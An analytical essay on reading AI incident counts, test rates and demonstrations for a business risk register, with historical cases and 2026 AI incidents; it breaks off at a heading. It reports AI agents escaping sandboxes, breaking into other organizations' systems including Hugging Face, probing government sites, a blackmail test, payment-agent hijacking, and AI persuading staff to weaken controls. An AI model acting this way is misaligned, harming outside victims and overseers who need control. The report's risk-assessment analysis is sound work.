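A count can lose even more of its context than a percentage when it is repeated elsewhere. In September 2026, Mills reported in the Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behavior. Mills's sources said the cases came from both internal tests and real use. In some of the tests, the companies had deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. The total included both failed and successful attempts to get past safeguards, and most cases were not known to have caused real harm.

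Mills also explained that the total could be so large because AI companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate produces many cases. According to the article, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 cases, and two million would produce 30,000. But the 1.5% rate is a poor guide to the total because it comes from adversarial tests in which the model couldn't complete its task without escaping, and most runs presumably put less pressure on the model. The total also covers many other kinds of misbehavior at more than one company.

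A count like this rises with the amount of testing. A company that doubles its tests will find roughly twice as many incidents even if its models are no worse, and a company that runs no tests will report none. The wholesaler's managers will greatly overestimate the danger if they read "tens of thousands of incidents" as tens of thousands of harmed customers. They may also pick the supplier that tested least if they choose the one with the fewest reported incidents.

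A rate is useful only if its denominator fits the question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of test runs. It then found the fourth in a set that the search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as severe. The table adds the UK AI Security Institute's accident with Claude Mythos 5 for comparison.

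| Cases | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 break-ins | About 141,000 transcripts of security tests with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 break-ins | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |
| 9 runs that overstepped the task | 43 runs with internet access on and safeguards off | 1 in 5 |

The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, even though it includes one more break-in, because the wider search covered a huge number of runs that had little to do with hacking. That breadth was useful for finding missed incidents, but it makes the rate nearly useless as an estimate of how often a model breaks in when it has the opportunity. All four break-ins happened in tests from one outside partner, after somebody mistakenly connected a supposedly closed simulation to the internet. A company worried about making the same mistake would need to know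 how many runs had that fault, and neither search provides that number.

### Several rates for one model

Two months after the 1.5% figure for Opus 5.5 appeared, Anthropic published the Siren rates for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, which include Opus 5.5. A manager who had read Mills in September and then saw the 32% in Cross's headline might think that Anthropic's models had become about twenty times as likely to escape, or that one of the reporters had made a mistake.

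The rates measure different things. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it had recently broadened its alignment tests to include impossible tasks, and the 1.5% comes from one such test. The table lists it beside Siren's rates, which are ranges across several new models.

| What the researchers counted | Situation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside, or trying to | Siren: weakened sandbox with bait outside | 21–32% |
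| Seeking to escape | Task impossible within the rules | 1.5% |
| Using outside resources without a reasonable claim to permission | Siren: weakened sandbox with bait outside | 0.6–1.6% |

The 1.5% measures attempts to get out, while Siren's lowest rates measure what the models did with things they had reached. The two tests therefore don't confirm each other, even though the 1.5% lies within Siren's range for misuse.

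Oddly, a model rarely tried to escape when its task was impossible, yet recent models often reached outside the sandbox when the task was routine. A likely reason is that a Siren sandbox has an easy way out and something worth having outside. If so, the strength of the wholesaler's own sandbox would matter more than the difficulty of the agent's tasks. But the tests may also have used different criteria for counting attempts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

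All of these tests are harsher than ordinary use. Siren runs the models without product safeguards, and Anthropic also left out its additional safeguards when it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent in coding and computer use, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5.1 misused outside resources in 12.7% of Siren's scenarios. By comparison, when Anthropic monitored the model in use, it found unwanted actions aimed at finishing the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

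These two figures don't cover exactly the same behavior, and they use different units. A completion is a single model output, and an agent may need hundreds of them for one task. If a task takes 200 completions and the unwanted actions are spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% per completion becomes about 2% per task. The wholesaler counts invoices, so a manager who copied the 0.01% into the register could understate the risk by a factor of 200.

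### The 80% of ransomware attacks

In the cases so far, the original researchers stated their conditions and other people dropped some of them. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dropped the most important condition themselves. The paper attributed 80.83% of ransomware attacks, in which software locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to criminals who use AI. Two of its four authors worked at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, a security company.

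The 80.83% figure is the share of 2,811 recorded ransomware incidents from 2023 and 2024 that came from eight criminal groups labeled "AI-enabled." It counts all 2,272 attacks by those groups, whether or not AI played any part in them.

With this method, the result depends heavily on a few labels. One group, LockBit, accounts for 815 attacks, and without it the share falls to 52%. Another, Akira, accounts for 314 attacks, or 11 percentage points of the share. Siegel and colleagues cite a web page beside Akira's name. Its title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a forecast about the year after the period they were counting.

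Siegel and colleagues measured the share of attacks by labeled groups, but their summary said that AI "drives" 80% of attacks. In September 2025, Sivesind reported in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" these attacks, and assured readers that the statistic was based on comprehensive real-world data. The incidents were real, but the data did not show what AI had done in them.

Two well-known security researchers objected. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Kevin Beaumont called the findings "almost complete nonsense". Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, complained that the paper gave no evidence for describing nearly every major group as using AI. It also described Emotet, which had been gone for years, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins laughed at the title and laughed harder at the methodology. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper later that year and posted a note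 saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel replied that the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare.

Beaumont also pointed to the records of companies that respond to break-ins. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as writing that attackers mostly get in with stolen passwords or through equipment that hasn't been updated. This doesn't quite prove that AI played no role, since a criminal could use a stolen password and still write the ransom note with a chatbot, but it is much better evidence about what a company should fix first. A wholesaler that believed the 80% figure might spend its money on protection against AI attacks and leave an old router without updates.

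Even a correct 80% figure would have been unsuitable for a risk register, because it is a share of ransomware attacks and doesn't measure how likely a company is to suffer one. The share could rise while the total number of attacks fell.

### Likelihoods from past incidents

Some teams draw on real incidents instead of test results. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that helps people do this for a new AI product. The system compares the product with 2,034 past AI incidents on features such as the technology and the field of use, and shows the five closest matches. A language model then writes a scenario in which the new product fails in a similar way. The system also displays ratings of the failure's likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which users can change.

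Tang and colleagues observed 21 people with experience of AI, including graduate students and researchers, as each assessed a product. The system recorded changes to the ratings, but the paper doesn't report how many people changed a likelihood or in which direction. One participant had first listed bias, misinformation and job losses from intuition, then decided after reading the incidents that "these are real cases, so I should adjust my scores". Another started with a gut feeling and found that the sources made the decision "feel more defensible".

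The first participant had a good reason to add risks to the list but a weaker reason to rate them as more likely, because incident databases don't record how many similar products ran without a failure. The system holds descriptions of 10,443 products, but dividing the number of incidents by that number would be meaningless because the incidents and products come from separate sources.

The second comment is about how easily the participant could justify a rating, and a rating can become easier to justify without becoming more accurate. Participants gave their revised plans higher marks on all 11 measures, including confidence. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control condition or independent assessment of the plans. They also compared their method of ranking incidents with a simpler one, and the language model GPT-4o chose theirs in 86% of comparisons. That test concerned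 the relevance of the incidents, so it can't show whether the likelihoods were right.

The participants were arguably most useful when they explained why an incident did *not* apply. One pointed out that a privacy case would be irrelevant to a company that already had its users' informed consent. Tang and colleagues used such objections to add 13 features, including the safeguards already in place, to the original eight. They concede that recording a safeguard doesn't show whether it would stop a particular failure. For AI agents, the list still lacks what the agent has permission to do and how hard an attacker is likely to try, both of which are important. Agents are also a growing part of the market. They made up 1% of the products in the first collection, which ended in October 2024, and 18% of those added later.

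### When a borrowed rate is defensible

Suppose another wholesaler has used the same agent for six months and offers to share its records, which show two wrong payments in 50,000 tasks. At that rate, a company with 100,000 tasks a year would have about four wrong payments a year. Because the estimate is based on only two cases, the records are consistent with anything from about one wrong payment every two years to 14 a year. The managers can use the estimate only if the two companies are similar enough in five respects.

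The other company needs to be using a similar model, preferably the same version. In Siren, the rate of misuse was 25.8% for Mythos 5 but no more than 1.6% for models that Anthropic released a few months later. Results also differ between developers. In a follow-up to its hijacking tests, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models remained more vulnerable than leading American ones. An agent's supplier can also replace the underlying model without changing the product's name, which would immediately make the other company's records out of date.

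The agents' permissions should also match. If the other company's agent only prepares payments and a person releases them, the two wrong payments are the ones that the person also missed. An agent that releases payments itself would probably make more wrong payments.

Safeguards can change a rate just as much. 杨 reports that in the Siren tests, a few lines in the system prompt that described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report a problem cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by between 68% and 96%. Two companies that give the same agent different instructions may therefore need different estimates.

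Attacker effort is the hardest to match because the other company may not know whether anyone has tried to attack its agent. If nobody has, its records are evidence only about ordinary mistakes, not about what happens once a criminal studies the product. The managers therefore shouldn't treat two errors in six months without an attack as reassurance about fraud.

Whether a borrowed rate needs adjusting for exposure, meaning how often the agent meets the dangerous condition, depends on where the rate comes from. A laboratory rate measures how often attacks succeed once they have arrived, so an organization borrowing it must estimate how often attacks arrive. The other wholesaler's rate already reflects how often attacks arrived in its inbox. The managers can use that rate directly if their own email is similar, but multiplying it by the chance of an attack would count exposure twice and make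 the risk look far too small.

A rate from a different setting can still serve as a rough upper or lower limit if the differences between the settings all shift it in the same direction. Siren's weakened sandboxes, bait and missing safeguards all make escapes more likely than they would be at a well-protected company, but a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which would make escapes less likely. The managers could still treat Siren's rates as a rough upper limit for unprompted escapes, but not for hijacking, because Siren includes no attacker.

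The other wholesaler's records also support only a limited entry. If a person releases each payment at that company and the managers plan to operate without that check, they could write "about four wrong payments a year from ordinary mistakes, probably more". They would have to leave the likelihood of a deliberate attack blank until they have test results for their own agent and know how often such attacks reach their inbox.

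## Cases in which a demonstration, an exercise or an incident preceded a decision

The wholesaler's managers might also look for precedents in other organizations that had to act after an alarming demonstration or a real incident. A case history can show the order of events, the reasons people gave and sometimes, through testimony or minutes, what they considered before deciding. It rarely shows what they would have done without the demonstration or incident.

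The best available way to judge whether a demonstration changed a decision is usually to find out what the organization had already planned. Even then, well-known cases are a poor guide to how often demonstrations change decisions, because people rarely write about the ones that were ignored.

### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory deliberately wrecked a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator in a test called Aurora for the US Department of Homeland Security. They sent commands that disconnected the generator from the grid and reconnected it out of step, until it shook, smoked and stopped. Power companies heard about the test within months, and CNN broadcast the footage in September.

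In January 2008, the federal energy regulator, FERC, approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid. The industry's standards body, NERC, had submitted them in August 2006, about six months before the Aurora test, under powers that Congress created in 2005. The test and its video therefore didn't start the process, though they may have led FERC to act faster or more firmly.

The advisory that NERC sent to utilities in June 2007 is much easier to attribute to the test, because it dealt with this particular weakness. It doesn't seem to have been enough, since in October 2010, more than three years after the generator broke, NERC issued a new alert on Aurora and required utilities to report their progress.

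The demonstration showed that commands alone could damage a real machine, but the engineers already had access to the equipment that controlled it. In *Myth or Reality*, a 2011 paper from a company that makes such equipment, Zeller pointed out that an attacker would also need to understand the local power system and find a breaker that could open and close quickly enough. The test gave utilities good reason to check their own breakers, but it didn't estimate how many attackers could carry out such an attack, so utilities had no new figure to enter in their risk registers.

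### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, was driving it on a highway in St. Louis. From Miller's house about ten miles away, they turned on the wipers and then cut the transmission. Greenberg had agreed to the experiment but didn't know what they would do.

According to a chronology that the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, later gave the US road safety regulator, an outside firm had found the weakness during a test in January 2014. The company offered a software update on July 16, 2015, but owners had to install it themselves or ask a dealer to do it. Wired published Greenberg's article on July 21, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles three days later.

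The engineering facts hardly changed between July 16 and July 24, so the article is the most likely reason that an optional update became a recall. An earlier private report of the same weakness to the company had not led to a recall. Comparing the two is close to a natural experiment on vividness, but an imperfect one, because the private report reached a few people inside the industry while the article reached customers and senators. Miller and Valasek had also shown much more serious consequences than the private report had.

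Fiat Chrysler had another reason to cooperate, because a dispute over the Jeep recall could have worsened its position with the regulator. On July 2, the regulator had held a public hearing on the company's handling of 23 earlier recalls, and it announced a $105 million penalty two days after the Jeep recall.

Miller and Valasek had taken over an unmodified car. They had also scanned the mobile network for vulnerable vehicles and estimated that there were up to 471,000, but the chance of a criminal attack was still unknown. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no injuries or complaints apart from the media demonstration. The recall was probably sensible anyway, since a software update costs very little compared with a crash.

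### Dark Winter

The scenario in Dark Winter, a two-day exercise held in June 2001, was persuasive but depended on a contested number. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three partner organizations ran the exercise at Andrews Air Force Base. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and other experienced officials played his advisers. In the scenario, terrorists had released smallpox in shopping malls in three cities and infected about 3,000 people.

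O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, who helped run the exercise, described it in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002). Less than two weeks into the scenario, the country had 16,000 cases in 25 states and was running out of vaccine. The players then received a worst-case forecast of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by the fourth generation of the disease.

The forecast depended on the assumption that each patient would infect ten others. The designers had taken this rate from smallpox outbreaks in postwar Europe, particularly winter ones, and some of those outbreaks did spread that fast at first. But Gani and Leach estimated a rate between 3.5 and 6 in *Transmission potential of smallpox in contemporary populations* (2001), after allowing for how hospitals had sped up early transmission. Meltzer and colleagues, some of them at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used a rate of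 3 in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (2001).

The table multiplies the 3,000 original cases by each rate. It leaves out vaccination and quarantine, which would reduce all of the figures.

| People infected by each patient | New cases in second generation | New cases in third generation | New cases in fourth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Dark Winter) | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
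| 6 (Gani and Leach, upper figure) | 18,000 | 108,000 | 648,000 |
| 3.5 (Gani and Leach, lower figure) | 10,500 | 36,750 | about 129,000 |
| 3 (Meltzer and colleagues) | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |

A rate about three times as high produces 37 times as many new cases by the fourth generation. The players had no good way to notice this, because they received the consequences of the rate as news, much as the wholesaler's managers would receive an inject. A player who doubted the rate of ten could not rerun the scenario with a rate of four.

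Nunn and others described the exercise to Congress in July 2001, and officials and experts cited it in the debate over smallpox vaccine. In November 2001 the government ordered 155 million doses. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million soldiers and a similar number of health workers. Only about 40,000 of the health workers were vaccinated.

By then, the attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters had made bioterrorism seem far more likely, and the administration suspected that Iraq might have smallpox. The government had already ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before Dark Winter. The exercise may well have given officials a shared picture of a shortage, but nobody can separate its effect on the later order from the effect of the letters.

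Researchers who used the lower rate still disagreed about policy. Meltzer and colleagues used a rate of 3 and concluded that 40 million doses should be enough. In *Emergency response to a smallpox attack* (2002), Kaplan, Craft and Wein also started from 3 but favored mass vaccination as soon as officials recognized an attack, because they doubted that health workers could trace contacts fast enough. So the contested rate mainly affected the scale of the imagined disaster, while the choice of remedy also depended on how well the health system would work.

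Dark Winter's most useful message was probably about the vaccine shortage, which anyone could check by counting the stockpile.

### What followed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody staged the harm, but the models were running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same.

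OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The reviewers published 91 pages in August. They had far more complete evidence than a recording picked by a company, but OpenAI limited the review to the week of July 7 to 13, although the events leading up to the break-in had begun in May.

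Several decisions followed at OpenAI and Anthropic, and their stated reasons differ.

| Time in 2026 | Decision | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI suspends some work in its research clusters | The Hugging Face incident |
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | The incident and early evidence about a new model, Astra |
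| Around September 1 | Anthropic announces that it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents with its own models |
| Late September | OpenAI announces another training pause | The need for additional safeguards |
| September 28 | OpenAI delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| November 30 | Anthropic delays its next training run by at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, with no specific incident |

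The August pause has the clearest connection to the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in as one of two reasons for the pause, along with preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

Even in this case, the chief executive's statements seem to conflict. In July, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, he told reporters that the slowdown came from an accumulation of research observations rather than a single decisive event, according to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. Both statements could be true, since OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the break-in and slowed its training later, but either one alone would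 oversimplify what happened.

The cause of OpenAI's September pause in training is easy to mistake. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* places the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed, on September 25, that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links the pause to a different event that month, when a research model gained limited internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, which would put the start of the pause around September 20, before the disclosure.

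If the 11-day figure is right, the pause began around September 20, before the disclosure that supposedly led to it. The disclosure could explain when OpenAI announced the pause, but not why it stopped training. Either way, the September pause wasn't a direct response to the Hugging Face incident, though that incident may have made OpenAI quicker to stop when something else went wrong.

*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report on the August pause, describes online commenters who wondered whether "safety" could become an excuse for a training run that was going badly. People outside the company can't easily tell a real safety pause from such an excuse. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, with quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, which gave it a possible reason to make excuses but also made a real delay more expensive. OpenAI's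 estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers is some evidence that the changes went beyond publicity.

### Calls for a slowdown

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites AI's increasing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face incident as his reasons. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Mills reported that the Hugging Face incident and later ones led top executives to call for a slowdown.

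The incident was therefore a stated reason, but the idea was older than Amodei's essay. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to the first training pauses. But the letter was partly a response to the summer's incidents, so the two can't be counted as independent causes.

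The July incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident supports the part of this forecast about how agents may behave, but it doesn't show how fast their abilities will grow or how well other companies will defend themselves. The forecast depends heavily on both. A planner who used it in a tabletop exercise would be including a number that others could dispute, as Dark Winter's designers did. Nobody can check the forecast yet, because the earliest date in Amodei's range is March 2027.

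People can also disagree about what a real incident means. Mills reported that some people at OpenAI saw the Hugging Face incident as a one-off caused by unusual testing, while Amodei thought every leading AI company should act as if it had happened to them. They disagree about which other tests and companies the incident applies to, and more detail about what happened in July won't settle that alone.

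### A delay that no incident prompted

Anthropic's delay is the clearest contrast. Amodei said the company would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January, or longer if its security and alignment work went badly. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him explaining that he wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

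If Amodei's account is right, the decision needed neither a new accident nor a new demonstration. Earlier events still played a part in the reasoning. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's voluntary steps as a continuation of the September essay, which had cited the July Hugging Face incident as a reason to slow down. "No incident prompted it" therefore refers only to the immediate trigger, and the July incident could still have influenced the policy behind the decision.

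Anthropic had several other reasons to announce a delay. Its shares had begun trading on November 19, after it raised $81 billion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters that day, and that a coalition had said a few days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. METR had reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. There were also rumors of an alarming advance in breaking encryption, which Anthropic had not confirmed and some experts doubted.

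Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Amodei described the delay as a significant concession, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The rise makes the concession look less impressive, since a decision is usually better evidence of sincere concern when it hurts the company making it. But Amodei couldn't have known how investors would react, and despite the one-day gain, the delay could still hurt Anthropic if a competitor releases a better model in February.

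### Decisions that staged evidence changed

None of these decisions about AI agents followed from a staged demonstration alone, and public records of such decisions are scarce. Among the older cases, the Jeep recall comes closest to following from a demonstration alone, though the regulator was already pressing the company. Private companies may well decide not to buy an agent after watching a recording, but they have little reason to make that decision public.

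The record is clearer for tests than for demonstrations. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Citing that finding, the company then introduced a requirement specifically for Astra that any use of the model with tools be monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

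OpenAI already had a written framework that defined what a "Critical" finding would require, so staff didn't have to invent a response while they were alarmed. The release delay in September was less formal. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised concerns about a model that was more persistent at finishing its tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorized behavior. Their concerns came from evaluating the product itself, which is much more relevant evidence than a recording of somebody else's agent. But OpenAI had announced a training pause only days before, and the evidence doesn't show whether it would have released the model otherwise.

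### The "rogue agent" story

Many reports of the 2026 incidents described agents "going rogue". In Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at Georgia Tech, says that only humans go rogue. Desai mainly objects that the phrase implies the agents were beyond their makers' control and the companies could have done little. If developers don't specify what software may do, Desai argues, they shouldn't be surprised when it tries everything that might achieve its goal. Computer scientists have known about this problem for decades.

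The evidence gives Desai considerable support. 杨 reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company had tools for monitoring what a model was trying to do but had not used them in this test because it had underestimated the system. Leaving them out was therefore a human decision. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Without it, readers can't check how clearly the agents were told where to stop, which they would need to know to test Desai's explanation.

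The scope of the outside review may have encouraged people to focus on the agents rather than the company. Investigators who receive a week of agent transcripts will learn most about what the agents did. To judge the company, they would also need records of who approved the test, what warnings staff had seen and why nobody had turned on the monitoring.

But clear limits may not be enough. In Anthropic's blackmail test, explicit prohibitions reduced the behavior but didn't end it. Some AI executives and safety researchers told Mills that it is hard to list every forbidden action because models find routes that people haven't thought of. Desai's point about responsibility doesn't remove this technical problem, because a company can be fully responsible for an agent and still not know how to make it reliable.

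An organization's view of who was at fault affects which remedies seem natural. If it blames the agent, it will probably look for a better-behaved model, more alignment research or more time. If it blames the company that ran the agent, the obvious remedies are narrower permissions, someone assigned to watch the logs, and legal liability. These remedies are compatible, and OpenAI adopted some of both kinds, but an organization with a small budget may pay only for the ones that fit its view.

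People similarly disagree about who should control the pace of AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning the race. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the first pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing and stronger preventive controls. A voluntary pause is a fairly good response if the problem is seen as dangerous technology, but a weaker one if the problem is seen as companies failing to monitor their own tests, because those companies decide when the pause ends.

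The wholesaler's managers will face a small version of this choice when they discuss their imaginary fraudulent payment. If they write down that "the agent went rogue", they will probably start by asking suppliers for a safer model. But if the facilitator asks who allowed the agent to pay an unchecked account, they can remove that permission the same afternoon.

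## Practices that make scenario evidence more informative

The wholesaler's managers can remove one permission in an afternoon, but they still have to judge the risk of the permissions they keep. Several practices could make a recording or an exercise more useful for that judgment. Some have good experimental support, mostly from medicine, while others are sensible recommendations that nobody has tested on decisions about AI agents.

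### What to report beside a demonstration

A presenter who shows a harmful run should also report the number of runs, how the testers chose this one, the result of the control condition, and how much the rate of harmful behavior changed when they varied the details. Reporting the number of runs and the selection rule guards against cherry-picking. The control condition shows whether the hidden text caused the behavior, and the variants show whether the rate depends on one particular wording. The critics who compared AI research with the ape-language studies ask for much the same.

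Fixing the selection rule in advance is still only a recommendation for AI agents, but there is evidence from medicine that it helps. In 2015, Kaplan and Irvin examined large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome before they started, only 2 did. The treatments had probably not become that much worse, but researchers could no longer pick the best-looking outcome afterwards. Other changes in trial methods may also explain part of the drop.

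Separate results for each variant of a scenario are useful because an average can hide a variant that works. Suppose the agent's supplier writes five versions of a hidden instruction to pay a stranger and tries each 60 times. The agent pays 0, 0, 1, 2 and 9 times. The overall rate is 12 in 300, or 4%, but a criminal who finds the last version succeeds about 15% of the time. The highest of five measured rates is usually a little above the true rate for that version, so the supplier should test it again before anyone relies on the 15%.

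Incident reports need similar details about the search. When Anthropic looked for break-ins across 481 million transcripts, it first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This description lets readers see where the search could have missed break-ins, because Claude never reviewed transcripts that the scan passed over. Anthropic had discovered the gap in its earlier search while assembling transcripts to share with METR, which suggests that preparing evidence for outside review can reveal mistakes before the review starts.

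### Showing the denominator

Even a complete report is of little use if managers misread the numbers. The security firm might say that its monitoring software catches 90% of bad payments and raises a false alarm on only 1% of good ones. If 10 of the agent's 100,000 payments a year are bad, the software flags 9 of those and about 1,000 good ones, so roughly one alert in 112 is real. Most people who saw only the two percentages would take an alert more seriously than that.

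The second version uses natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within one group. In 1995, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems of this kind, including one about breast cancer screening. When the information was given as percentages, 16% of answers followed the correct reasoning, compared with 46% when it was given as counts. They later found a similar improvement among doctors. In a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, most people failed with either format. On average, 4% solved the problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies.

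These experiments test arithmetic, usually without a story alongside the numbers. In a 2005 study closer to the wholesaler's situation, Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel asked people to imagine having heart disease and choose between two treatments, using success rates and patient testimonials. The mix of testimonials influenced people's choices much less when they saw a picture of the success rates as well as the figures. For a rate of 3 in 1,000 tasks, the firm could show a grid of 1,000 squares with three colored in. The finding is promising, but it comes from hypothetical medical choices, and a grid won't work for a rate of one in a million, which would need a thousand of them.

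The denominator should also stay the same throughout a presentation. In a 1997 experiment by Yamagishi, people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. A firm could exploit this without saying anything false by reporting leaks per 10,000 runs and its own software's misses per 100.

### Private estimates and structured discussion

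Before watching the recording, managers should each privately write down an estimate, so they can later see how much the recording changed it. In a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students estimated facts such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. When they could see one another's answers, the answers became more alike without becoming more accurate as a group. A confident finance manager who speaks first could have the same effect on colleagues' estimates.

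Asking people for a numerical probability also helps. Betsch and colleagues found in 2015 that stories about individual cases most affected verbal ratings of risk, while numerical probabilities mostly followed the statistics people were shown. A manager who says "very risky" after the recording may therefore be reporting a feeling that would not show up in their percentage estimate.

Groups can combine private answers with discussion. In the IDEA protocol, people investigate a question, estimate the answer privately, discuss their reasons and estimate again, and then a facilitator combines the answers. Hemming and colleagues tested it with 76 people on 14 future events at the Great Barrier Reef and scored the answers after the events. Combined estimates were nearly always more accurate than individual ones, and the discussion improved both. Most of these practices have weaker support, but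 the participants could draw on years of reef records, while the wholesaler has hardly any records of its agent.

Without such a discussion, AI experts disagree a lot about risk. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, gave eight researchers five written scenarios in which an AI system persuades staff at an AI company to weaken its controls. In one, an engineer approves a code change with a security hole. Each researcher ranked the scenarios by risk, and nearly every scenario received every rank from most to least risky. One researcher had used the ranking scale backwards, and Levy and colleagues corrected this after checking.

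The researchers' written reasons show that they were partly answering different questions. For the code change, one thought persuasion would raise the chance of a bad decision by less than 5 percentage points, because automated monitors would catch the hole. Others said more than 30 points, and one of them expected engineers to trust a coding assistant that had been reliable so far. Researchers who gave low estimates tended to count the safeguards, while those who gave high ones tended to assume that the attack had already got past them. They also really disagreed on some points, such as whether an emotional bond with an AI system would sway a security engineer.

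Levy and colleagues recommend stating which safeguards exist, asking for separate estimates under different assumptions, and using the IDEA protocol, which they had no time to try. At the wholesaler, one manager may assume that the bank phones before any large transfer, and another may assume it doesn't. Averaging their estimates would hide this disagreement, which a call to the bank would resolve.

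*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks over the next five years. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, see other people's responses and can revise their own. Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. When they assumed practical safeguards were in place, only five risks stayed above 10%.

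The highest average, for dangerous AI capabilities, was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual answers must have varied far more. If 30 experts had rated this risk, an interval that wide would imply a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, and with 100 it would be about 24. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A company could use the study's method of asking the same people about the same risk with and without a safeguard, but it shouldn't enter 21.5% in its own risk register.

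### Scenarios that differ on purpose

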